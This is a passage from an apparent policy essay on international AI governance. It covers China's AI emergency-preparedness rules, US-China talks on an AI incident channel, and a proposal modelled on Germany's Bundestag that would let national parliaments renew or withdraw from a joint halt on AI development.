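China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 4 doesn't bind one of the two governments that would run the MIRI agreement. That makes China's domestic procedures more important. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

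Much of this could fit an international agreement. The severity levels could help define when one country must warn another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test for dangerous abilities at set intervals, restrict access to critically dangerous models during the response phase, and investigate failures afterwards without blaming individuals. Foreign inspectors could also use the test results. Chinese regulators can act quickly too. They restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in state-owned enterprises and government agencies soon after it spread through companies and local governments in early 2026.

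The limits on officials are harder to match. China's Emergency Response Law requires officials to choose the measures that best protect people's rights, and to end them once the danger is under control. These duties resemble the requirements in California's plan to use the least restrictive measure and to rescind it. But no Chinese court or legislature is independent enough of the Communist Party to enforce them against its leaders. Any outside check on China would have to come from inspectors and other governments.

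The US and Chinese governments are at an early stage of cooperation on AI risk. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said both countries would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A former US security official quoted by VOA thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations allow. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, which fits poorly with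 a council of only the United States and China.

### A vote for national parliaments

One way to bring a joint halt closer to voters would be to let it continue only if national parliaments renewed it. The MIRI draft gives them no such vote. If every member's parliament had to agree, the halt would be fragile. Suppose ten parliaments must each approve a renewal and each does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is

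0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If eight of the ten were enough, the chance would be about 99%. But a halt could continue if a country with few chips left, and probably could not if the United States or China did, so counting every parliament equally makes little sense. The US Congress might well refuse, whereas China's full National People's Congress has never rejected a bill put before it, so China could reasonably complain that only the United States had a real way out.

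Germany has a more modest arrangement for military missions. The Bundestag must approve each deployment of armed forces abroad, even as part of a NATO or UN operation, and usually does so for a year at a time. In an emergency the government can send troops first and seek approval afterwards, but must bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag has never refused a request, though ministers have to explain each mission in public and may avoid proposing missions they expect it to reject. A refusal would end only Germany's part in the operation.

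An AI agreement could copy this by treating a parliament's refusal as notice of withdrawal. The country would stay bound for 12 months, giving other members time to check its data centres or renegotiate, so one lost vote would not immediately restart a race. Voters would have a real way out only if the agreement also let a departing country keep some of its chips, subject to inspection. Bombing another country's data centre needs a separate rule, because refusing a later renewal cannot undo it. Unless an attack is imminent, the parliament of the country sending the aircraft should vote first.
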